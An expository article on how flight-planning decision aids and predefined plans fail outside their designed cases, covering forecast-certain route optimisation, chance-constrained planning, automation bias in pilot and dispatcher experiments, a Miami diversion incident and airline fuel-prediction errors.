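# How decision aids and predefined plans fail outside the cases they were designed for: evidence from flight planning and dispatch

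## What brittleness is and why flight planning shows it

A decision aid is software that recommends or evaluates courses of action while a person keeps the final decision. It is designed for certain situations, called its designed cases, and in those it may do better than the person using it. Brittleness is a sharp loss of quality when a situation falls outside the designed cases. People learn to correct for an aid that is a little wrong every day, but a brittle aid can give good advice for months and then make a bad recommendation that looks exactly like the good ones. Written procedures and predefined plans can be brittle too, since the people who wrote them also had particular events in mind.

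Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, trace brittleness to four sources. The designer may fail to anticipate a scenario. The designer may knowingly use an oversimplified model of the task because a better one would cost too much, take too long or require technology not yet available. The designer may anticipate a situation but wrongly predict how the software will behave in it. Finally, the programmers may implement a sound design incorrectly.

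These causes of brittleness call for different remedies. Testing the program against its specification should catch a good share of implementation faults, but it will not catch a scenario that nobody thought of, since nobody wrote a test for it. The designer knows about a deliberate simplification from the start, but someone who reads the program's recommendation years later may not.

Airline flight planning was a suitable test case for Smith and his co-authors. A computer can search far more routes than a person can and calculate the fuel for each. But the weather often differs from the forecast, and pilots and dispatchers know things about storms that aren't in the software.

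### Replanning a flight that is already in the air

A flight plan sets out the route, altitudes and headings for a flight. The route is a series of navigational fixes (named points on the map) joined by jet routes (designated high-altitude airways). *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports that crews rarely fly the original plan exactly; minor changes are frequent and major ones common. Plans change because storms develop in unexpected places, tailwinds weaken, congestion holds an aircraft below its planned altitude, a runway closes or a passenger falls ill. En-route replanning means changing an aircraft's route, altitude or destination in flight. Its most drastic form is a diversion, a landing at an airport other than the planned one.

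Three parties take part in a flight. The flight crew fly the aircraft and see the weather ahead on their own radar. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and can refuse or impose a route. The dispatcher, an airline employee on the ground, plans and follows flights. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for the preflight planning, delay and release of a domestic flight. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight's progress, pass on safety information, and cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, they sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely.

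The rules put safety first, but a good plan also saves fuel, arrives on time and spares the passengers a rough ride, and these aims conflict. A wide detour around a storm burns fuel that the crew may want later if the destination closes. A change of altitude may avoid turbulence but lose a tailwind. Schedules add pressure too. The FAA's guidance on operational control, *AC 120-101 CHG 1*, records a recommendation from US accident investigators that the agency instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to stay on schedule.

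*An Experimental Evaluation of Weather Avoidance using Route Optimization* (Dorneich, Olofinboba and colleagues, 2002) describes how dispatchers planned routes in bad weather. A dispatcher might have three or four radar sources open at once, usually on different screens from the route. The airline kept a stock of approved "company routes" between each pair of cities, and the dispatcher typically took the first one that cleared the weather, with little regard for fuel or time. On days of heavy storms, air traffic control prescribed routes from a playbook. Dispatchers also differed in what weather they thought worth avoiding, so two of them could leave quite different safety margins on the same day. Software that shows the weather and the route on one map and computes the cheapest route around the weather has an obvious appeal under these conditions.

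Planning a flight around thunderstorms is difficult because the storms are hard to forecast. Hentzen, Kamgarpour and colleagues explain in *On Maximizing Safety in Stochastic Aircraft Trajectory Planning with Uncertain Thunderstorm Development* (2018) that thunderstorm cells last only about 30 minutes. A cell that matters to an aircraft an hour away may therefore not exist yet. For short horizons, meteorologists issue nowcasts, which extrapolate the storms currently on radar. The Spanish nowcast that Hentzen and colleagues analysed came out every 10 minutes and covered up to an hour ahead. It predicted the position of each cell's centre but not the cell's size, although cells grow, decay, split and merge, and new ones appear between them. The position error grew with the forecast horizon, and large errors were more common than a normal distribution would imply. So many cells had vanished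 after 40 minutes that the researchers dropped the longer horizons from their analysis.

### Optimal in the model and wrong in the weather

Layton and colleagues built a route-finding tool into the Flight Planning Testbed, a research system from Ohio State University and NASA. The user set a maximum level of turbulence, a maximum level of precipitation and a destination, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. In symbols:

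$$\min_{r}\; L(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{T}(x,t)\le T_{\max} \;\text{ and }\; \hat{P}(x,t)\le P_{\max} \;\text{ at every point of } r$$

Here $r$ is a route to the destination and $L(r)$ is its length. $\hat{T}(x,t)$ and $\hat{P}(x,t)$ are the turbulence and precipitation forecast for place $x$ at the time $t$ when the aircraft gets there, and $T_{\max}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the user's limits. The actual turbulence $T$ and precipitation $P$ appear nowhere in the problem, so the forecast is taken as certain.

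A solution can therefore be optimal and still be a bad plan. A route that clears a forecast storm by one mile satisfies the constraint as well as one that clears it by a hundred, and the optimiser will choose it if it is shorter. When an obstacle blocks the direct line, the shortest way round touches the obstacle's edge, like a string pulled tight round a post. So the optimiser tends to place the aircraft where a small error in the forecast does the most harm.

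An invented example shows the reversal. Route A is 600 nautical miles long and route B is 660. At 450 knots they take 80 and 88 minutes. A storm lies near route A, about 40 minutes ahead, and the forecast puts its edge 25 miles from A and 70 miles from B. The airline wants a margin of 20 miles, the minimum that AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, recommends to its readers. Both routes pass, A is shorter, and the software returns A. Now suppose that forecasts of this kind have the following record:

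| Position of the storm's edge on arrival | Chance | Distance from route A | Distance from route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 70% | 25 miles | 70 miles |
| 15 miles nearer the routes | 20% | 10 miles | 55 miles |
| 30 miles nearer the routes | 10% | Inside the storm | 40 miles |

Route A loses its margin 30% of the time and route B never does. If a crew that finds route A blocked must make a late detour that adds 40 minutes, the average time on A is 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 92 minutes, against 88 on B, so the longer route is faster on average. This calculation counts only the expected time, with no extra weight for caution. The two routes break even at a 20% chance of a late detour, because A saves 8 minutes and a detour adds 40. At a 10% chance, A would again be faster on average, at 84 minutes, but one flight in ten would still need a late detour. Whether that is acceptable is a question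 about safety, which a formula that minimises distance does not take into account.

A flight plan can fail even when the storm is where the forecast put it, because the aircraft may be late. Kandoria, Kim and Samyal (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards*, demonstrate this with a simulated flight over Houston by a small, highly automated aircraft. One hazard became active 600 seconds into the flight, just when the aircraft was due to finish its first segment. A check using fixed times found no conflict, but the same check found one when the researchers added 139 seconds of uncertainty to the arrival time. They designed the route to pass the fixed-time check, so the simulation shows how this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Their uncertainty estimate covered the actual flight time on only 16 of 23 real airline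 flights.

The same simplification appears outside research prototypes. Hentzen and colleagues note that Dynamic Weather Routes, a tool that American Airlines tested in operation for two years, computed corrections to flight plans around storms without accounting for uncertainty in the weather. They largely attribute this to the forecasts, most of which came without any measure of reliability, making it hard for designers to include uncertainty.

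### Limiting the chance of meeting a storm

The crudest fix is to enlarge every storm on the map until it covers any plausible error. This improves safety but, as Hentzen and colleagues note, it also sends aircraft on long detours to avoid unlikely outcomes, and when there are many storms it may leave no permitted route. The right size for the margin is also not obvious. In *Modeling Probabilistic Safety Margins in Convective Weather Avoidance Within European Airspace*, Núñez Portillo, Franco Espín and Valenzuela Romero (2025) derived margins from recorded traffic and weather radar, and got a collection of observed margins rather than a single figure.

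Another approach puts the risk itself into the constraint:

$$\min_{r}\; L(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(r \text{ meets a storm}) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest risk the user will accept. Engineers call this a chance constraint. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, developed a method for solving such problems and tried it on an aircraft avoiding obstacles. In the invented example, counting any loss of the 20-mile margin as meeting the storm, a limit of 5% rules out route A and leaves route B.

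A risk limit applied to each point along a route can allow much more total risk than the same limit applied to the whole route. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023), which concerns robots moving among other road users, limits the risk over the entire planned trajectory. *A Probabilistic Storm Avoidance Concept for En-Route Flight* (Franco, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that caps the risk at each point instead. If a route crosses five stretches of sky, each with an independent 10% chance of holding a storm, every point meets a 10% cap, but the chance of meeting at least one storm is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Real storms are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a dispatcher who took "10%" for the risk of the whole flight could badly underestimate it.

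Franco and colleagues took a nowcast and shifted its storm cells at random to make 100 versions of the next hour. They then calculated the share of versions in which each patch of sky fell inside a storm or its 10-mile safety margin. Their tool closed every patch where that share reached the user's chosen risk level and found a route around the closed areas.

Researchers simulated 988 flights through a real storm over Germany in June 2017 and compared them with flights whose crews set out on the original route and avoided storms as they met them. Those crews made an average of 0.99 unplanned deviations per flight. With the risk level at 10%, the average fell to 0.67, and flights of about an hour arrived an average of 48 seconds later. At 50%, there were 0.87 deviations per flight and the average delay was 24 seconds. At 90%, the number of deviations did not fall, but the delays they caused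 were shorter.

That is a favorable trade-off, but the comparison favors the method because the original routes ignored the storm completely. The simulation therefore cannot separate the benefit of using probabilities from the benefit of planning around the storm at all. A better model of uncertainty also extends the range of cases a method is designed for without covering every case. Here, the random shifts move the storm cells but never enlarge them or create new ones, although growth and new formation are among the main reasons nowcasts fail. When new storms fill the gaps between the old ones, the computed risks would be too low.

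### The person as the safeguard

Some situations will always lie beyond that boundary, so designers usually leave the final decision to a person. Smith and colleagues call this the typical "safety valve", in which someone "in the loop" applies their own expertise before anyone acts. In the invented example, a dispatcher who has seen summer storms grow would look at route A, decide that 25 miles is too close, and choose B. In 1994 Layton and colleagues saw no real alternative, because there were no adequate methods for reasoning about such uncertain events and weighing safety against cost and comfort. Some of those methods exist now, but US rules still leave the decision to release a flight to the captain and the dispatcher.

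The safeguard depends on the person's judgement staying independent of the advice it is supposed to check. If a suggested route affects which alternatives a dispatcher examines, or how threatening a storm appears, the software and its human check can fail on the same flights. In experiments with pilots and dispatchers, Smith and colleagues found that a suggestion shown early can influence their judgement in this way.

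Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or its absence, instead of checking other available evidence. A dispatcher makes an error of commission by accepting a suggested route despite radar evidence against it, and an error of omission by missing a closing gap between storms because no alert appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

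Complacency means monitoring automation less often than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. A dispatcher following a dozen flights on a stormy afternoon might leave one computed route unchecked for half an hour, about as long as a storm cell lasts. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not cure complacency. They see it as overlapping with automation bias, with attention central to both.

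## How an early computer suggestion changed pilots' planning

Layton and colleagues tested whether people catch bad advice. They gave 30 airline pilots the same four storms to plan around and varied how much of the planning the computer did. The computer's route was reasonable for three of the storms. It was poor for the other because the software treated the forecast as certain. If pilots judged routes independently of the software, they should have chosen the poor route about as often when the computer proposed it as when it did not.

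The pilots were all men and flew for eight major airlines. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, gives their airline experience as 1,200 to 28,000 hours, with an average of 9,300. Pilots with more experience did not perform noticeably better or worse, nor did those who knew more about computers.

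### Three versions of one planning tool

Each pilot worked at two screens. One showed a map with the weather and the planned routes, and the other listed every leg of a route with its altitude, fuel and arrival time. Pilots could compare up to four routes and switch between the current weather and a one-hour forecast. According to Smith and McCoy's *Enroute Flight Planning* (1991), the team matched the simulated speeds and fuel consumption to those of a Boeing 757 so that the figures would fit what pilots expected.

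Ten pilots could only sketch routes by clicking on one navigational fix after another, while the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and times. Ten others could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the route-finder for a route. The last ten had both tools, but at the start of each case their map already showed a computer route that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The experimenter told them they could accept that route, keep the original plan or develop their own.

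The researchers randomly assigned each pilot to one version. Every pilot trained for about an hour and a half, then worked through the four cases in the same order, thinking aloud while the computer logged each action. Afterwards, the researchers asked each pilot to evaluate the whole range of possible routes, including any he had not considered.

| Pilots out of ten who | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
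|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: planned routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: went north, the better direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: planned routes in more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: planned routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
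| Case 4: planned routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Two storms where the computer's route was sound

Case 1 was a flight from Portland to Northbrook, outside Chicago. The dispatcher had planned a southerly route to avoid a front, but the front had moved south and produced a solid line of thunderstorms. Their tops reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. There was a gap between two cells, but the forecast showed it closing.

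All 30 pilots went north, but they differed in how much room they gave the storm. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early and passed close to the bad weather. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with a route-finder took it, compared with two of the 10 who sketched their own routes. Six of the sketchers stayed farther from the storm. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than 0.4% of the time. However, two of the sketchers left the original route later than they could have and burned more fuel.

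The computer also affected how widely the pilots searched for routes. Six pilots in the sketching group worked out more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Half of the automatic group never displayed the jet routes, which they would have needed to find an alternative. Every route the pilots chose in Case 1 was reasonable, so the case shows that the computer strongly influenced their choice but provides little evidence about whether that influence is dangerous.

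In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, the computer's suggestion helped. A line of thunderstorms lay straight ahead, and its southern end looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting. The two detours were about equally long, but the northern one had a tailwind and the southern one a headwind. Nobody in the automatic group went south, but four of the ten sketchers did, using about 3% more fuel and taking 8 minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map.

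Only three of the ten pilots who could request a route from the route-finder looked at the wind, compared with seven of those who sketched their own. Nine of the ten still went north, and they got the tailwind because the computer's route happened to have it. Layton and colleagues say the route-finder minimised distance, which would make the tailwind partly luck, but Smith and McCoy say it minimised fuel.

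### A cautious setting and a dangerous route

Case 3 was the one in which the computer aid was brittle. Two minutes into a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms covered a large area ahead, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. One of the tallest storms was on the planned route. Pilots could go around to the east or west, but both directions had problems.

With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer returned an eastern route that ran between two severe thunderstorms and extremely close to where an intense cell was forecast. When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer returned a western route, which the researchers considered much better. The stricter limits produced the more dangerous route because they ruled out light rain in the west but allowed the gap between the two severe storms, where the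 forecast showed no rain. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could easily have grown together.

The researchers chose the case because the automatic suggestion would be poor, but they used real weather data. Four pilots in the automatic group flew the eastern route, as did three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group.

Individual pilots' behavior is more informative than these totals. One pilot in the automatic group compared the suggested route with the original plan before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, but dropped it after seeing moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet along its last third, and took the computer's route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

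A pilot in the on-request group started from the same eastern route because he had asked the computer for a route with no turbulence or precipitation. He too sketched a western alternative and found moderate turbulence near its end. But he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence, studied the weather trends for some time and chose the western route. A third pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation from the start, received the western route and accepted it without seeing the eastern one.

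Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. Two sketchers each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another planned a route east around the entire storm that needed 24% more fuel than the western route. The one sketcher who chose the poor eastern route built it one fix at a time. At each fix he asked which next fix lay further from the nearest storm, and he never compared east with west as a whole. Afterwards he said that west was clearly preferable.

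### A storm on which pilots disagreed

Case 4 was simpler. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots had to plan around a single storm near Dallas that was drifting slowly northeast. Pilots normally pass upwind of a thunderstorm, but here the shorter detour, to the north, passed downwind. The southern detour used 368 pounds more fuel, about 2%, and took 3 minutes longer. Seven pilots in the automatic group followed the computer's suggestion to go north, while five went north in each of the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One pilot in each group stayed on the original route and flew over the storm.

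The pilots who went south had good reasons. Smith and McCoy collected one pilot's remark that "It's 3 minutes longer to the south, but that stuff's moving to the north." Another accepted using extra fuel for a smoother ride. The pilot who had repaired the western route in Case 3 asked the computer for a route twice and got the northern one both times, but he went south after considering how wrong the forecast might be. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer influenced pilots less here because there were far fewer plausible routes to search.

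### How sketching led pilots to doubt the forecast

The think-aloud records from Case 1 may explain the wider berth. A sketcher had to choose each leg of his route. At one fix on the way round the storm, he had to decide whether to stay north for another leg or start turning south towards Chicago. To decide, he zoomed in and could see that the southern leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. That raised the question of what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. One sketcher talked about the system moving north and new thunderstorms appearing, then looked at how much further north he could go.

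Pilots who received a finished route had no such decision to make. Eighteen of the 20 looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country, where a narrow margin is hard to see, and then checked the total time and fuel. One of them was satisfied because the route gave him "a shorter flight plan and plenty of fuel at arrival." Nothing in his commentary suggests that he considered a forecast error or a wider route.

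In their NASA report, Smith and colleagues describe this as an effect on two stages of planning, generating options and evaluating them. The link between the stages matters because drawing a route, though slow, leads the planner to inspect the places where the route could fail. Software that draws the route removes that prompt to inspect, even though every weather display is still one click away.

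Pilots in the on-request group decided for themselves to use the route-finder and chose its settings, yet in Case 1 they accepted its route as readily as the automatic group did. In that case, at least, a finished route influenced pilots whether or not they had asked for it.

The experiment's designers had made the same omission. They had predicted in general terms that pilots given an automatic suggestion might think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they had not expected this to matter in Case 1, where they had looked at the computer's route and found nothing to question. They concluded that designers need to work through specific scenarios in detail, because they cannot tell from a general prediction where the problem will occur.

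### Why "overreliance" explains too little

Layton and colleagues think it is too shallow to say that the pilots who chose the eastern route relied on the computer too much, and Case 3 is their best evidence. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group planned routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the on-request group. Yet the automatic group also chose the largest number of poor plans.

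The researchers found two habits behind this result. Several pilots rejected the western route solely because of the moderate turbulence near its end, without weighing it against the severe storms in the east. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of choice elimination by aspects. Seeing no other alternative, they then took the computer's route by default, without putting it through a comparable test.

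Checking for forecast turbulence could not have revealed the weakness of the eastern route. The computer had built that route to avoid all forecast turbulence, so any display that used the same forecast would show none along it. Even a pilot who took the trouble to check both routes for turbulence was using a test that favoured the computer's route. He needed to consider a factor that was not part of the software's calculation, such as what would happen to the gap between the two storms if they grew.

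Advice to trust the computer less would help little if a pilot already doubts its route enough to draw another. He also doesn't fit the usual definition of automation bias very well, because he consulted other evidence. His comparison was uneven, and a remedy would have to address that. Automation bias better describes Case 1, where most pilots with a finished route never considered a second direction.

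The label is still somewhat useful because it predicts the direction of the error, and an airline that wants to know whether its crews catch bad routes may not care much which thought process failed. The detailed explanation also depends on how the researchers interpreted what pilots said aloud, which leaves out any thoughts the pilots didn't voice. Nobody varied the map view separately from the source of the route. An experiment could test the explanation directly by showing the computer's route already zoomed in on its closest approach to the storm. If the explanation is right, more pilots should then choose routes farther from the storm.

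### How strong the evidence is

According to the longer report's summary, one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but the counts were four pilots and one. The published paper gives no significance test for these choices. Its figure of 0.022 for Case 3 refers to how many pilots explored more than one direction.

Fisher's exact test is suited to groups this small. It takes the five poor plans as given and calculates how often chance would put at least four of them in the automatic group:

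$$P=\frac{\binom{10}{4}\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{5}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{5}}=\frac{2100+252}{15504}\approx 0.15$$

Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 0.30. So if the suggestion had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about three experiments out of ten. The difference between 40% and 10% is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +60. With one poor plan among the ten sketchers, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group had chosen the eastern route. To detect a true difference of 40% against 10% reliably, the researchers would have needed between 30 and 40 pilots in each group.

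In Case 1, nine pilots in the automatic group and two in the sketching group took the computer's route, and the same test gives about 0.005. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a suggestion changes which route pilots choose, but only weak evidence that it leads more of them into danger.

The count for the on-request group is also in some doubt. In December 1991, when 27 pilots had taken part, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the nine in that group had chosen the poor route. The final paper reports three out of ten. One more pilot could have raised the count to one at most, so the researchers must have reclassified some of the earlier choices, which the published paper does not mention. By the final count, pilots did about as badly with a route they had requested as with one that appeared unasked, whereas by the interim count only the unasked suggestion caused trouble.

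The evidence about poor advice also comes from a single storm, which was always the third case. By then the automatic group had received two good suggestions. This order resembles real service, where people come to trust a brittle aid on ordinary days, but it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of the storm from the effect of the order. In thesis experiments with lay people on simple tasks, Zhang found that participants were especially likely to follow wrong recommendations when decisions were difficult and after they had used the system repeatedly. Both conditions were present in the storm case. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, using the same cases.

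### Later experiments with pilots

Two newer experiments make the danger more credible. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator a tool for choosing a diversion airport. The tool had four versions, each used by eight pilots. In the last of three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg and the tool recommended Hanover. Hanover was filling up with other flights that could not land at Hamburg, but the tool did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information shown in its table.

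Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had the same table but no recommendations (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02 one-sided, 0.04 two-sided). The two pilots with recommendations who did consider traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. This is close to the 1994 result, although a different kind of information was missing. But the flawed advice again came last, after two scenarios in which nearly everyone had ended up agreeing with the tool.

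In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) had eight helicopter pilots fly simulated courses with a plain map, a suggested route, and a display of the range of possible routes. They varied the sequence from pilot to pilot so that order would not skew the comparison. The software could plan only routes with a single turn between two targets. In one situation it was not designed for, a shorter route with two turns led through a gap between two areas of bad weather. In another, a new area of bad weather appeared that the software did not register.

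Pilots chose the best route in 14 of 16 such situations with the plain map, but in only 6 of 16 with a suggested route. All eight found the gap on the plain map, but only two found it when a suggestion was on the screen, although the suggestion didn't cover anything up. When the new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots with usable fuel estimates set off on a leg they thought they could finish and ran out of fuel. All three were using the display with the suggested route and had gone the longer way round the weather. None of them made that error with the plain map. The pilots still liked the display with the suggestion best, even when they knew its advice was wrong.

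In both experiments, some pilots followed the computer's suggestion although a better route existed. In Case 3 they chose the gap between two storms over a safer route. In the helicopter task they avoided such a gap even though it offered a shorter route, so suggestions do not simply make pilots bolder.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect outside aviation. Pathologists made an estimate from tissue images, saw an AI system's figure and then gave a final answer. In a statistical model of the final answers, the pathologist's first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI figure 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The AI figure influenced the final answers whether it would have improved the first estimate or made it worse. A crew replanning around a storm often has little time, so the influence could be stronger in flight than in the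 laboratory.

### How rare brittle cases would have to be

Smith and McCoy argued in 1991 that if a suggestion makes people more likely to choose a route, whether good or bad, its value depends on how often the route is bad and how serious the consequences are. They thought "keep the person in the loop" was too vague to guide a design. They wanted designers to estimate how likely each kind of situation was, how people and software would perform in it, how serious a failure would be, and which design had the best expected result overall.

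The 1994 figures are enough for an illustration. Let $q$ be the share of replanning decisions that are brittle cases. In a routine case, an automatic suggestion saves an average amount $s$. In a brittle case, it raises the chance of a poor plan by $a$, and a poor plan costs $c$ on average. The suggestion is worth having as long as

$$(1-q)\,s > q\,a\,c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q < \frac{s}{s+ac}$$

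Take $s$ from Case 2. Four in ten sketchers burned 3% too much fuel and nobody in the automatic group did, so the average saving is 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% of the flight's fuel. Take $a$ from Case 3, where the difference was 0.3. The experiment has no value for $c$, since nobody flew the routes, so it has to be an assumption. If a poor plan leads to a long detour that burns 24% extra fuel, the same as the most wasteful sketcher's route in Case 3, the limit is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.3 × 24), or about 14%. Costlier outcomes lower it quickly:

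| Assumed average cost of a poor plan | Suggestions pay if brittle cases are rarer than |
|---|---|
| 24% of the flight's fuel, for a long detour | 1 in 7 |
| All of the flight's fuel, for a diversion and its consequences | 1 in 26 |
| 1,000 times the flight's fuel, for damage or injuries | 1 in 25,000 |

These costs are averages over all poor plans, including the many flights on which the gap stays open and nothing happens. A small chance of an accident can still put the average in the bottom row. The calculation leaves out the 8 minutes that the better route saved in Case 2. Including them would raise the limits somewhat.

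Among the routine cases, suggestions helped most in Case 2. If only one routine case in three brought a saving that large, the limits in the table would fall to about 1 in 19, 1 in 76 and 1 in 75,000. The value of $a$ is also very uncertain. If it is zero, suggestions do no harm in brittle cases and there is no limit. But the later experiments found gaps of about 60 percentage points among the airline pilots and 50 among the helicopter pilots, and a value of 0.6 would roughly halve every limit. The saving in Case 2 is uncertain too, since a Fisher test comparing four pilots with none gives p = 0.09.

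An airline might be able to tell from its own records whether brittle cases are rare enough when the harm is a detour or diversion, but this is much harder when the harm is damage or injury. To be 95% confident that brittle cases are rarer than 1 in 25,000, the airline would need about 75,000 replanned flights with no brittle cases, and it would have to recognise a brittle case even when the storm left the gap open.

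## What dispatchers do with computer-generated routes

Dispatchers plan routes all day and see more of the weather than a crew does, so they might catch bad advice that pilots miss. The researchers behind the Flight Planning Testbed repeated the pilots' experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* examines when and how computer-generated plans improve or worsen dispatchers' planning, and how well dispatchers judge a situation that calls for a new plan.

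In their 1997 paper on brittleness, Smith and his co-authors analysed the dispatchers together with the 30 pilots. According to the abstract, an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare routes, and a poor one can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. The researchers found this influence in the two groups combined. Neither the 1993 abstract nor the 1997 one gives the dispatchers' choices case by case, so the abstracts don't show whether dispatchers took the poor route through the Texas storms as often as pilots did.

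Adding the dispatchers could still strengthen the pilots' result, in which four pilots in the automatic group and one of the sketchers chose poorly. If the dispatchers were spread evenly over the three versions of the testbed and chose poorly at the same rates as the pilots, the combined counts would be 8 of 19 in the automatic group and 2 of 19 among the sketchers. The two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test would then fall from about 0.30 to 0.06, so the result for this one storm would still be borderline.

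Planning was also easier on the testbed than in a real operations centre, because the weather, winds and fuel figures were all on the planner's own two screens. In actual operations, someone in another building may be the only person who knows the fact that spoils a plan.

### How a flight to Miami lost its good route

*Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) describes a Boeing 727 flight from Dallas to Miami. A line of thunderstorms stretched across Florida from Tampa Bay to the Miami area. The dispatcher could see the whole line and thought it might endanger the flight. When the aircraft was over the Florida panhandle, he recommended that the captain cross to the Atlantic coast and approach Miami from the northeast, ahead of the storms. The captain agreed, air traffic control approved the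 change, and the aircraft turned east.

The controller of the next sector refused the new route because the east coast had too much traffic, and sent the flight back to its original route down the west coast. The captain complied but did not tell the dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other flights and believed he had dealt with this one. Traffic on the west coast then forced the aircraft to slow to 180 knots, which made it burn more fuel.

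The storms moved southeast, as the dispatcher had predicted. They shut down Miami just as the crew were preparing to turn towards it, and controllers put the aircraft in a holding pattern with no firm time for leaving. The captain contacted the dispatcher only after this. By then, storms covered the flight's usable alternate airports or blocked the way to them. Key West was in the right direction, but the airline had no authorisation to land that aircraft there. Low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms as it passed south of Miami. They met very heavy turbulence but landed without serious injuries.

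| | Knew | Did not know | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Where the storms were heading | That a controller had refused the new route | To move on to other flights |
| Captain | That the flight was back on its old route | How the storms were developing over southern Florida | To accept the old route without calling the dispatcher |
| Second controller | How much traffic was on the east coast | That the old route would trap the aircraft | To refuse the new route |

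The forecast and the dispatcher's plan were both right. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to how the system divides the work. Dispatchers and traffic managers make the overall plan, while crews and controllers adjust it in flight. This usually works because most adjustments have only local effects, but it fails when a local adjustment removes the reason for the overall plan and nobody tells the planner. An organisation can therefore be brittle in the same way as software, because it also relies on a simplified model of the task.

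A wider view of the weather would probably have helped this crew, because the captain could have looked at southern Florida before accepting the old route. But crews with their own weather display might call the dispatcher less often, and a crew that received all the data for every possible problem would have too much to take in.

The other remedy is software that alerts the dispatcher when a flight changes course significantly. Its designer would have to define "significant" in advance, and a dispatcher who relied on the alerts would miss whatever the definition left out. In the Miami case, the controller had returned the flight to the route the airline originally filed, so software that compared its path with that route would not have alerted the dispatcher. Smith and colleagues add that it is especially hard to detect a change that a crew should have made but didn't.

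### Predicted savings that left out the traffic

The captain of the Miami flight had authority over it but lacked the dispatcher's knowledge of the weather. Smith and colleagues also studied a case in which dispatchers gained authority without the knowledge they needed to use it well. This increased fuel use but did not reduce safety.

FAA traffic managers, who try to prevent more aircraft from converging on an area than its controllers can handle, used to decide which routes airlines could fly. From 1992 airlines could ask for other routes. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year and got approval for 75% of them, which saved an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel. The requests took a lot of staff time at both the airlines and the FAA, but they also taught airline staff where the bottlenecks were. In 1995 the FAA began to let airlines file the routes they preferred, within certain limits.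 The conversations about bottlenecks then largely stopped, although this was when dispatchers most needed the information.

One dispatcher described filing routes under the new rules as "shooting ducks in the dark." The airlines' planning software predicted how much fuel a preferred route would save, but did not account for controllers rerouting the flight later because of congestion.

Over five months, the researchers compared predicted with actual fuel consumption on 267 regular flights at a major airline. Each flight had a fixed departure time and aircraft type, and the airline had filed it at least 20 times. Of these, 94 routinely burned more than predicted, whereas chance would account for about 13 at the 5% significance level the researchers used. For roughly a fifth of the 94, the extra fuel exceeded the saving the software had predicted. A flight from Dallas to Orange County, California,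 should have saved an average of 759 pounds compared with the FAA's usual route. It burned 1,013 pounds more than predicted, so the airline lost an average of 254 pounds per flight.

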